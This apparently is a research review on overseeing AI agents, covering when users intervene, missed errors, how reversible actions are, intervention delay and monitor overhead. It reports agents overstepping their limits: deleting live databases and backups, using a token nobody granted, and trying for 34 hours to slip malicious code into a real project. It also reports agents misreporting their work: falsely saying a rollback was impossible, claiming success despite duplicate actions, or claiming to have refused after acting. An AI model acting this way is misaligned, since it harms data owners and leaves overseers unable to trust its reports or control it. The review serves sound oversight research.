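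Users often intervened because the agent had made a mistake or was stuck in a loop. They also took over when a page had elements the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus, and some stopped it to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo. Other interventions had nothing to do with errors. For example, a participant might ask for toothpaste and realise that the brand mattered only after seeing the agent's choice. No monitor can detect that kind of mismatch, because the user hasn't yet expressed the preference.

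Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups:

- "hands-off" users, who rarely intervened;
- "hands-on" users, who intervened often and alternated with the agent;
- "collaborative" users, who stepped in selectively, relatively early, and then returned control;
- "takeover" users, who stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves.

The sample had only twenty people, and the method had to produce four groups, so the groups are best read as descriptions of this sample. They do suggest that one fixed rule for interrupting won't suit everyone.

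The researchers then trained models to predict interventions. They report that accuracy improved by 61.4 to 63.4%, meaning percentage points, over untrained models that did very badly. Their best model classified 85.3% of steps correctly, the same accuracy as always predicting that the user won't intervene. Converted into counts, its results were 8 of the 37 interventions in the test predicted and 8 false alarms over the other 214 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, predicted 16 interventions but raised 59 false alarms.

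Even so, users liked an agent that asked for their input only when such a model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than the original twenty people's ratings of the earlier agent. Only four people rated both agents, and assignment was not random. The gain may also come from interrupting less often, whether or not the predictions were good. A comparison with an agent that asked equally often, but at random times, would help show whether the predictions mattered.

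Overseers do more than intervene while an agent is working. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the results afterwards.

### Errors that people overlook

An overseer has to recognise an error before deciding what to do about it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short Python functions with a coding agent. Some of the agent's functions were correct, some contained an error that the supplied checks revealed, and some contained one that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic behaviour.

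Overseers found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors in the agent's code. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that the agent's work is sound.

Participants did more than run the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often the extra work couldn't have exposed the error. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the error in 35 cases, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant.

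Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed one, they also spent a smaller share of the time typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Someone who approves an agent's actions every few seconds can't check them this way. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors, and beginners fixed 17%.

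Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, people overseeing a capable agent will tend to become less careful, because most of its work gives no reason for suspicion.

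Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found similar problems with an agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. Another user saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but trusted it anyway.

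In a second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised only 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two formats, so the comparison is rough. But several people accepted wrong answers because the agent's procedure looked reasonable, which suggests that a tidy account of the steps can hide a mistake in one of them.

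Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display around requirements and assumptions and tested it with twelve people. Participants found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

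## Which actions can be undone, and what happened when they could not

When overseers miss an error, the damage depends on whether anyone can undo what the agent did. Restoring an earlier version of a file takes a minute, but nobody can take back an email that its recipient has read.

### Grades of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five grades and suggest a policy for each.

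| Grade | What undoing it takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Act |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file under version control | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Refunding a payment | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
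| Irreversible | Nothing works | Leaking a password, or deleting a database that has no backup | Never act alone |

An action can be undone only if someone saved the earlier state in full, whoever took the action has the authority to restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen or used the changed state. A public post fails the last condition even though its author can delete it.

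Compensating for an action is weaker than restoring the original state. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle failed requests and counted a double charge as an error even when the agent refunded it, because the customer had still paid twice.

Waghmare and Sufi also graded 536 tools that agents can call. Of these, 333 change nothing. Among the other 203, only 31 are restorable and 18 compensable, while 115 are irreversible. These grades are drafts and may be too lenient. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's proposals in batches, the new grade was stricter than the draft for 67 tools and more lenient for six. Part of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, neither of which is clear from a tool's name.

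### One command, several grades

Suppose an agent opens a database transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all), deletes a table, notices its mistake and cancels the transaction. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested this sequence on four databases. In PostgreSQL and SQLite, the table came back. MySQL and MariaDB automatically close a transaction before they delete a table, so cancelling it afterwards did not restore the table.

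They then gave four small open models tasks with hidden hazards, such as an instruction to free up disk space, on nine databases with standard settings. For five of the databases, the table shows how often the agents destroyed records marked for preservation, and how often the loss remained after the researchers tried the database's own undo functions.

| Database | Trials with a loss | Trials with a permanent loss |
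|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| ClickHouse | 68 of 432 | 17 of 431 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 of 432 | 59 of 432 |
| MySQL | 66 of 432 | 66 of 432 |
| SQLite | 67 of 432 | 67 of 432 |

The agents did damage about equally often on all five. Cassandra had no permanent losses because it saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table. The figure for MySQL is probably too high, because MySQL normally keeps a log from which an operator may be able to rebuild data, and the researchers cleared that log before each trial. Across all nine databases, in more than half of the trials with a permanent loss (215 of 392), the agents destroyed only a backup copy.

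The layout of the data can matter as much as the software. On Valkey, another of the nine databases, 23 of the 57 permanent losses came from a command the agent meant for test data. The command empties whichever database the agent is connected to, and every connection started in the one with the live data. If that database had held the test data instead, the same command would have done what the agent intended.

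Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text from an unsaved rich-text editor.

### How engineers make actions reversible

A snapshot is a saved copy of the state before an action. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking one automatically before every destructive action, though this protects only what the system controls. Snapshots work well where they apply. Kaya and colleagues used scripts to carry out 80 combinations of a mistake and a database. Without a backup, 68 permanently destroyed protected records, but none did with the minimum backup that each vendor recommends. This was an easy test, since the backup was fresh and nobody had done any legitimate work since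 it was made.

Transactions hold changes back until all of them are ready. They seldom work across several companies' services, so engineers instead use compensating actions, which reverse earlier steps. In a "saga", each step has a matching compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't get a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system that lists executed actions so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), some effects have no compensating action, and when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others.

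A dry run shows what an action would do before it happens. For example, an agent about to delete branches by a name pattern can first list the branches that match. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026) describes a system that extends this idea. Before each action that changes something, the system predicts the effect, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests these with harmless lookups. It goes ahead only if the tests rule out every objection. On difficult tasks in AppWorld, the simulation of phone apps, its success rate was 14.9 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method when the model reasoned at length, and 25.2 points higher when it didn't. These figures measure completed tasks, not how much harm the checks prevented.

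Delayed deletion keeps data for a while after someone deletes it. By default, ClickHouse lets users restore a table for eight minutes after deleting it. Kaya and colleagues tried to restore tables within seconds of the mistake, so an overseer who took ten minutes to notice would have had more than the 17 permanent losses listed in the table.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Undo functions are still rare in agent research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Reversing an effect on the outside world was even rarer than reversing a change to the agent's own memory.

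Restoring an old state can destroy good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, an agent made a bad edit and someone else then changed another paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the later change every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later change, but when both had edited the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. In Git, after a colleague had added a newer commit (a saved set of changes), the standard command for undoing the last commit removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

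A restored database may still contain something dangerous. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, one scripted mistake created a new administrator account. On MySQL and MariaDB, the account survived the restoration because the backup covered only the application's data. An overseer who restores such a database should check the list of users separately.

The agent's beliefs can also remain after its actions are undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes these beliefs from the state of the world. Software can always reset the beliefs by cutting text from the agent's context, but it can only partly reset the world, and the two can easily become inconsistent. If someone restores the files but leaves the context alone, the agent may rely on a repair that no longer exists, a problem that *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns about. Resetting only the context may be worse, because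 an agent that has lost its memory of sending an invoice may send it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together and keeps notes from earlier attempts. This stops the agent from relying on lost repairs but doesn't retrieve an invoice that was already sent.

Agents also do harm while trying to recover. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied AppWorld agents whose code had failed after making some of its changes. The agents usually rewrote the code and ran it again. In 30 of 143 cases this did damage that lasted until the end of the run, and the estimated rate across all such failures was 24.6%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, and the rest deleted a user's data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule that checked for repeated calls detected only 41% of the harm.

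An agent is especially likely to repeat an action when a service carries out the request but the confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small Llama models on business tasks such as renewing a subscription. Without faults, the agents succeeded 83.5% of the time. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Automatic retries duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. Keeping a local log of the agents' actions barely helped, because the agents couldn't tell from it whether the remote service had acted.

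Li found that six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, checked whether an action had taken effect before trying it again, and duplicated it in only 0.5% of cases. But when the original request was merely slow, they checked, found nothing and repeated it, and both requests took effect in 56% of cases. The agents did better on actions they could not check, because they usually asked a person instead. That person was simulated and always knew the truth, which makes asking look better than it would be in practice.

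The overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every service accepted idempotency keys, which are labels used to tell a service to carry out a request only once. An overseer who sees an agent about to repeat a payment after a timeout should therefore check whether the retry carries the original key, and hold the retry if it doesn't. The agent's final report is little help in finding duplicates, because in 90% of the runs with one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

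### Do models notice that an action is permanent?

If agents reliably paused before irreversible actions, an overseer could leave most of these decisions to them. Models react to permanence when asked about it. *DelegationBench* pairs scenarios such as moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently. Making the action irreversible reduced how often models chose to go ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. The size of the effect is uncertain because some of the pairs also differed in other ways.

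The same models were less careful when they did the task themselves. Across all scenario types, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of its runs, and the other nine models also asked less often when acting. Three of the models later received explicit written rules about when to ask, and they then decided correctly at least 97% of the time. Someone who wants an agent to ask before permanent deletions should probably give it an explicit rule instead of relying on its judgement.

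Li found no evidence that agents actually behaved more carefully when an action was irreversible. After an unclear failure, agents repeated an irreversible action, such as sending an email, without checking in 9.6% of cases, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference could be chance, but extra care would have made the rate lower for irreversible actions, not higher.

An undo function can even make agents more likely to act when in doubt. In one task from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to cancel the reservation under a certain name. The search showed one reservation but reported that two existed. In tasks like this, 36 older agents went ahead in 54% of runs. Thirteen of them were also tested with a reversible action and a restore tool, and agents that had previously held back acted more often. Acting would be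 reasonable if the agents told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone, but 11 of the 12 agents that acted did this in at most half of the runs where they acted. The newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled, though they weren't tested with the restore tool.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. An overseer who reads only the final message would conclude that nothing had happened.

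Models may also overlook a step that removes an option without appearing to change anything. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built an artificial world in which the agent can travel back in time once, but can't change any fact it has already read. In a quarter to three quarters of episodes, several models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the record they needed to leave unread. A reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and a reminder on every record prevented most. The setting is far from ordinary work, but the results suggest that a warning works best at the moment of the action.

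### Oversight that depends on reversibility

Published guidance ties oversight to reversibility. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deletions and messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. It also counts actions through other companies' services as reversible, depending on conditions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) is stricter and treats anything the agent's own system can't restore alone as irreversible, including deleting a file from someone else's storage. The stricter rule seems safer for an overseer, who can't count on another company's help.

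AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run without human involvement, medium-risk actions run while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. An automated filter removes clear violations before they reach a reviewer, who sees the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. If no reviewer responds in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back on a safe default, which for an irreversible action should presumably be to do nothing.

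The simple rule of stopping an agent only when its next action is irreversible can fail if an overseer grades each action separately, because actions that are reversible individually may not be reversible together. Suppose a company has a table of customers and one backup copy. Deleting the backup is reversible because someone can copy the table again, and deleting the table is reversible as long as the backup exists. An overseer who had graded both actions in advance would allow both, and the data would be gone.

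Regrading each action in the current situation partly fixes this. Once the backup is gone, deleting the table is irreversible and the overseer stops it. But deleting the backup already deserved attention. Although it destroys nothing anyone is using, it makes every later mistake far more damaging, so a much smaller risk of error then justifies a pause. The agents that Kaya and colleagues tested often deleted backups. In 61 trials where they were asked only to free up disk space, the backup was the only protected thing they destroyed.

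A leak can also consist of steps that look harmless. Reading a private file changes nothing, and opening a web page usually changes nothing either. But an agent that has read the file can put its contents into the web address it requests, which sends them to the page's owner. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats web requests as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 29 runs in which hidden instructions had hijacked an agent and the harmful action was identifiable. Their rule would have paused that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a rule that paused only actions that write something.

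The new rule added only nine pauses to the 1,895 that the simpler rule would have caused in 1,209 harmless runs. But both rules interrupt often. Under the new rule, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without a pause. With so many requests, approval fatigue could cancel out much of the benefit.

An action can also become irreversible over time. A file in the trash may become unrecoverable after 30 days and a deleted ClickHouse table after eight minutes, and other people may start building on a wrong edit within the hour. An overseer who decides to wait because an action is reversible needs to know how long it will stay that way.

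### Four incidents

Kaya and colleagues summarise three cases in which an agent deleted a company's live database. The fourth case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

| Incident | First error | Notice | Stop | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent changes a live database during a declared freeze | After the deletion | Too late to stop | Database deleted, later restored |
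| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The agent works from an outdated record of the company's systems | After the deletion | Too late to stop | Database and automatic snapshots deleted, restored a day later |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent uses an access token from an unrelated file | After the deletion | Too late to stop | Database and the backups beside it deleted, later recovered |
| AISI, July 2026 | From 25 July, agents act against real people and organisations | 28 July | Activity ends on 28 July | No known lasting harm |

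The founder of SaaStr, a software community, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By the founder's account, the agent deleted the database and then said that a rollback was impossible. Replit's rollback function restored the data. The agent's claim was as dangerous as the deletion, because an owner who believed it might have given up or overwritten recoverable data. After an incident, an overseer should check the recovery options without relying on the agent.

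At DataTalks.Club, a coding agent was moving the company's systems to a new set-up when it ran a command that deletes every cloud resource on a list. The list was out of date, and the command deleted the live database along with its automatic snapshots, so the company couldn't use them to restore it. Amazon's support staff found another snapshot that the company couldn't access itself. The time to intervene was before the command ran, when a dry run would have shown that it would delete the live database.

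The PocketOS agent was working on a test system when its login details failed. It found a token with far too many permissions in another file and used it to delete the storage volume holding the live database. The provider recovered the data from its own backups and later changed its software to delay deletions. An overseer had an earlier warning here, because the agent had begun using a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Kaya and colleagues ran an experiment in which they planted an administrator's password where agents with limited permissions might find it. The agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database refused a request. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password.

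AISI was testing how well models can attack computer systems, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to Red Sky Alliance, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came across a real open-source project whose name shared a keyword with the fictional test scenario. The agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into the project by hiding it in a proposal that also fixed a genuine bug. It researched the project's maintainers and went through three versions of the code.

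According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team discovered the incident on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. The institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), records 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the project's developer rejected the code. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring to its tests.

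Many of the agent's steps were reversible in a narrow sense, since anyone can withdraw a proposal or close an account. The irreversible step would have come when the developer accepted the code and users began to download it. An overseer who waited for an action irreversible in itself would have let the agent work for 34 hours and then relied on the developer, a stranger, to refuse the code.

The agent may not have known that its actions had real consequences. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers weren't sure when the agent understood this, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models reached real systems because of a mistake in a test's set-up. When Anthropic investigated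 such incidents, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to treat any action as permanent, even if it is good at recognising irreversible actions.

A single case can prove that something is possible and show which safeguard failed and which held. It can't show how often agents delete databases, because nobody counts the runs in which they don't, and owners who restore their data may never report the loss. It also can't show that a different model or a more attentive overseer would have prevented the damage. AISI's figures are hard to treat as a rate, because one attempt may account for several of the 19 instances and the tests ran without the usual safeguards.

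In all three database cases, the data was restored using a copy or function that the agent couldn't reach. People may be more likely to report such cases, but the trials on Cassandra fit the same pattern. The agents there made as many destructive mistakes as elsewhere, and every one was undone using automatic copies.

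## What delay costs

In all three database incidents, the owners learned of the deletion too late to prevent it. *Intervention latency* is the time, or the number of agent steps, between an error and the moment an intervention takes effect. It has five parts:

$$L = L_{\text{visible}} + L_{\text{notice}} + L_{\text{decide}} + L_{\text{deliver}} + L_{\text{stop}} .$$

### From the error to the stop

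The first part of the delay is the time before an error becomes visible, which an overseer can't shorten by reacting faster. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, errors on desktop tasks showed no visible sign for a median of 17 steps.

Someone or something then has to notice the sign and decide what to do. A monitor that reads every step does both at once. The monitor in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) took 1.57 seconds to review a tool call and explain its verdict. Llama Guard, which outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds in the same test. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 0.6 seconds for its monitor.

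Other monitors start only after the work is over. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people. Such a monitor can reveal misconduct, but it can't interrupt the interaction it reviews.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly people respond. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports approval waits of 1.0 to 1.2 seconds per round, too short for a person to read most requests carefully. In the study of Python programmers, people who fixed a hidden error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, though that includes the repair. AISI's security team noticed its agents' unsanctioned activity three days after it began.

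A correction also takes time to reach the agent. In Claude Code, one typed at the start of a ten-minute test run waits ten minutes unless the user presses Escape.

Finally, the pending actions have to stop. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that passes a cancel order only to running tools that support cancellation. The others presumably run to the end. If a remote server has already accepted a request, it may still carry out that request after the tool that sent it is cancelled.

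### Zero, 12 or 360 further steps

If an error is visible immediately, an agent that takes $s$ seconds per step completes $\lfloor L/s \rfloor$ further steps before an overseer who needs $L$ seconds responds. With ten-second steps, the agent completes no further steps if a monitor responds in five seconds, 12 if a person responds in two minutes, and 360 if a person responds in an hour.

Real step times vary a good deal. GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step in the *SAFETY SENTRY* test. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a desktop agent that took about 23 seconds per step, calculated from the paper's published times.

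| Overseer answers in | 3.75 s per step | 10 s per step | 23 s per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 minutes | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 960 | 360 | 156 |

The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, which is 20 to 30 seconds at ten seconds a step. By the time a person responds two minutes later, the agent has already fixed most of the errors it will ever fix, and an interruption could only disrupt those runs.

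For many of the remaining errors, the same person comes too late. Twelve steps after the decisive error, about 80% of the failed terminal runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, though a person could still have rescued some of them. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so after an hour the run would usually be over.

The one advantage of delay is that a slow overseer interrupts fewer runs needlessly, because the agent is less likely to fix an error that is still open after two minutes.

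That advantage disappears when the actions do harm. If the agent is issuing a wrong refund at every step, the two-minute overseer lets it issue 12 more. Even the five-second monitor, which allows zero further steps, may act too late, because the faulty action has already run.

### Checking before each action or alongside the agent

A monitor can hold each action until it has finished checking it, which lengthens every step by the time the check takes. Or it can read the record while the agent keeps working, which doesn't delay the agent, but an action may then take effect before the monitor has finished checking it.

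Several systems have published the overhead of checking first. The table gives added time as a share of the agent's step or task time.

| Check | Added time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permission checks and audit logging in *Persona-Execution Separation* | 0.04–0.07 s per round | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 0.15 s per step | 4% |
| *StepGuard* | 0.60 s per call, 2.5 s per task | 7% |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s per step | 42% |

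The percentage delay depends on the agent's speed as much as on the monitor's. The check that adds 42% to a 3.75-second step would add only 7% to the desktop agent's 23-second step. Whether the delay is worthwhile also depends on what the check reports. Llama Guard doesn't explain its verdicts, so anyone who receives an alarm has to work through the whole situation to find out what is wrong.

Checks use tokens too. Zhao and colleagues report that HiSentinel, which checks each coding action before it runs, raised Qwen3-Coder's average token use per task from 0.29 to 0.43 million. Because the agent also solved more tasks, the number of tokens used per solved task hardly changed (0.97 million without HiSentinel and 0.98 million with it). For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, tokens per solved task rose from 0.43 to 0.62 million. These figures count all tokens equally, although tokens from a monitor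 with 1.7 billion parameters need far less computing than the agent's.

An overseer can save most of the overhead by checking only actions that change something. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents whose users try to talk them into breaking a company's rules, measured two versions of a model-based check that works this way and found that they added an average of 0.69 and 0.91 model calls per episode. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, they wrongly blocked actions in 4.3% and 8.2% of harmless cases. A check built from fixed rules, which someone has to write by hand, added no model calls and wrongly blocked nothing, but it blocked only three actions, compared with 21 and 51 for the model-based checks.

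An overseer can run its checks while the agent keeps working, as Wink does. How much protection this loses depends on the action. A verdict that arrives after 1.57 seconds comes before GPT-5.5's next action, so at most one bad action gets through. That matters little if the action is reversible, so the overseer can hold only irreversible actions until the check is complete and let the rest run.

### Agents waiting for an answer

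If a person does the checking, the agent may spend more time waiting than working. Waghmare and Sufi's stricter rule for irreversible actions would have caused 1,904 pauses in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run. A run of 27 steps at ten seconds each takes four and a half minutes. The pauses would add an average of about three minutes per run if each answer took two minutes, and more than an hour and a half if each took an hour.

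A two-minute pause takes as long as 76 of the automated checks in *SAFETY SENTRY*. Having a model check every risky action therefore saves time if it avoids even a small share of the requests to a person.

A waiting agent uses almost no computing power, and its user may have other agents to attend to. The delay matters most when somebody needs the result soon, or when the situation changes before the user answers. If an agent asks to buy a plane ticket for $240 and the user agrees an hour later, the price may have risen above what the user approved. Software that holds an action for approval should probably check again, just before running the action, that it still makes sense.

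### When the screen changes in the meantime

Even without an overseer, an agent acts on information that is slightly out of date. Su and colleagues cite a measurement on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, in which the agent acted an average of 6.5 seconds after its screenshot.

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) separates four moments in an agent's response to a screen change: the screen changes, the agent's software receives the new image, the decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. Two responses that take equally long can fail for different reasons. If a notification disappears before the decision is final, a newer screenshot could have prevented the agent from acting on it. If it disappears afterwards, only delivering the action faster would have helped.

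In one of Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3.8-27B had to click a balloon that moved while the model was thinking. They compared three ways the software could respond to the movement: keep the planned click, restart the model with a new screenshot, or keep the plan and update only the position. The table shows the number of successes in 100 attempts.

| Movement | Keep the click | Restart the model | Update the position |
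|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One jump, then still | 0 | 99 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at two pixels per second, the original click would have hit it every time, so the restart caused all 100 failures. Restarting the model more than doubled its response time, adding up to 6.1 seconds, and the balloon kept moving in the meantime. A restart worked only when the balloon moved very slowly or stayed still after its jump. The same probably holds for an overseer who makes an agent reconsider, because the new decision is better informed but arrives later.

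Updating the position took about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang wrote these updates specifically for each task. An update can't help when the right action itself changes, as in their task with a trading signal that reverses. The agent then has to decide again, whatever the delay.

Su and colleagues tried interruption on more realistic tasks with NightWatch, a system in which a small model monitors the screen while the agent works. NightWatch cancels the agent's reasoning when a dialog, an error or a new page appears, and discards a planned click if the target has moved. It also wakes the agent as soon as the screen settles, instead of after a fixed pause. In a colour-matching game, the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce its click. NightWatch discarded that click, which would have hit the wrong colour, and the agent's next click solved the task.

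On 49 web tasks with changing pages, NightWatch raised the success rate of the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash from 39.5% with the ordinary loop to 44.2%. Without the ability to cancel reasoning, NightWatch's rate was 30.6%. These differences are less convincing than they look because the ordinary loop scored only 33.3% when the researchers rebuilt it in their own software with the same two-second pause, a drop larger than NightWatch's gain. With Qwen3.8-27B, NightWatch did not change the success rate.

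The effect on misdirected clicks is clearer. When NightWatch couldn't discard actions, the target had changed before 15.9% of the agent's targeted actions, compared with 3.6% for the full system. Interrupting also wasted very little work. On the OSWorld tasks, NightWatch threw away 2.5 seconds of reasoning in a task of about ten minutes.

A slow watcher did not help the agent. With a model more than 30 times larger than NightWatch's, each call took 7.6 seconds and the agent succeeded on 32.7% of the web tasks, about the same as with a fixed pause. NightWatch's model takes about a quarter of a second to check before a click. The researchers had also trained this smaller model for the job, so speed may not fully explain the difference in results.

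### Changes that come late in a coding task

A changed requirement may reach the agent after it has built much of its work on the old one. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing of a change matters. They let a coding agent work up to a certain point, saved its history and files, and continued from there twice, once with nothing changed and once with a change to the task or its surroundings. They did this at nine points, from early to late, in each of 120 scenarios, with 17 coding systems.

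All 17 agents did worse when something changed during the task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the continuations without a change and 25% of those with one. In one scenario, a colleague adds a function to the web framework Django while the agent is repairing a bug. GPT-5.6 Sol first used the function, then deleted it, and all 39 of the original tests still passed.

Late changes did more damage than early ones for the strongest systems. The next table compares the first three points with the last three. A success counts only if the agent succeeded in both continuations or had already finished the task before the change.

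| System | Late changes compared with early ones (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −20.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | −15.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −12.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −11.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +1.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +3.0 |

The last three systems had average scores between 5% and 8%, which could not fall much further. Their results therefore don't show that weaker agents cope better with late changes.

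The results apply only loosely to an overseer who corrects an agent, because the timing figures combine all 12 kinds of change and only three concern what the agent should do: a newly revealed constraint, corrective feedback and a revised goal. The others include edits by colleagues, altered tools and outdated information. The scoring is also strict. Every system scored zero on two kinds of change, and an agent could fail for not looking up the current information again after its last edit, even if its code worked.

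Still, late changes caused a large loss in all four of the strongest systems, which is a reason to tell an agent about a new requirement at once. Waiting for the agent to correct itself makes no sense here, because it can't discover a requirement that nobody has told it.

Huang and colleagues also tested what helps after a change. In five of the systems, they first added a notice of the change, then added a fresh look at the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the score by 6 to 9 points, and removing the old conversation helped most in four of the five systems. A larger token budget also helped, but only up to four times the original amount. An overseer who corrects an agent late may therefore do better to restart it from the current files with a short summary than to add another message to a long history.

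### Whether agents obey a stop order

An overseer who sends a stop order by message relies on the agent to carry it out. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do so in simulated work such as warehouse transport and dispensing medicines. In each episode, the agent was told to stop or pause while operations were still queued, and a simulated user pressed it to finish. Each of 12 models went through 134 episodes.

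Llama-4-Maverick, one of four models that judged the episodes, rated the agent's behaviour unsafe in 12.3% of them, averaged across the 12 models tested as agents. Most of that average comes from one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, at 91%. The other 11 averaged 5%, and GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had no unsafe episodes.

The choice of judge can greatly affect the results. Llama-4-Maverick also judged that agents mishandled corrections in 85% of episodes, but Jia and colleagues count corrections among the lower-risk areas, based on their main judge, GPT-5.4. They put failures to stop in the same group, so the two judges at least broadly agree on stop orders.

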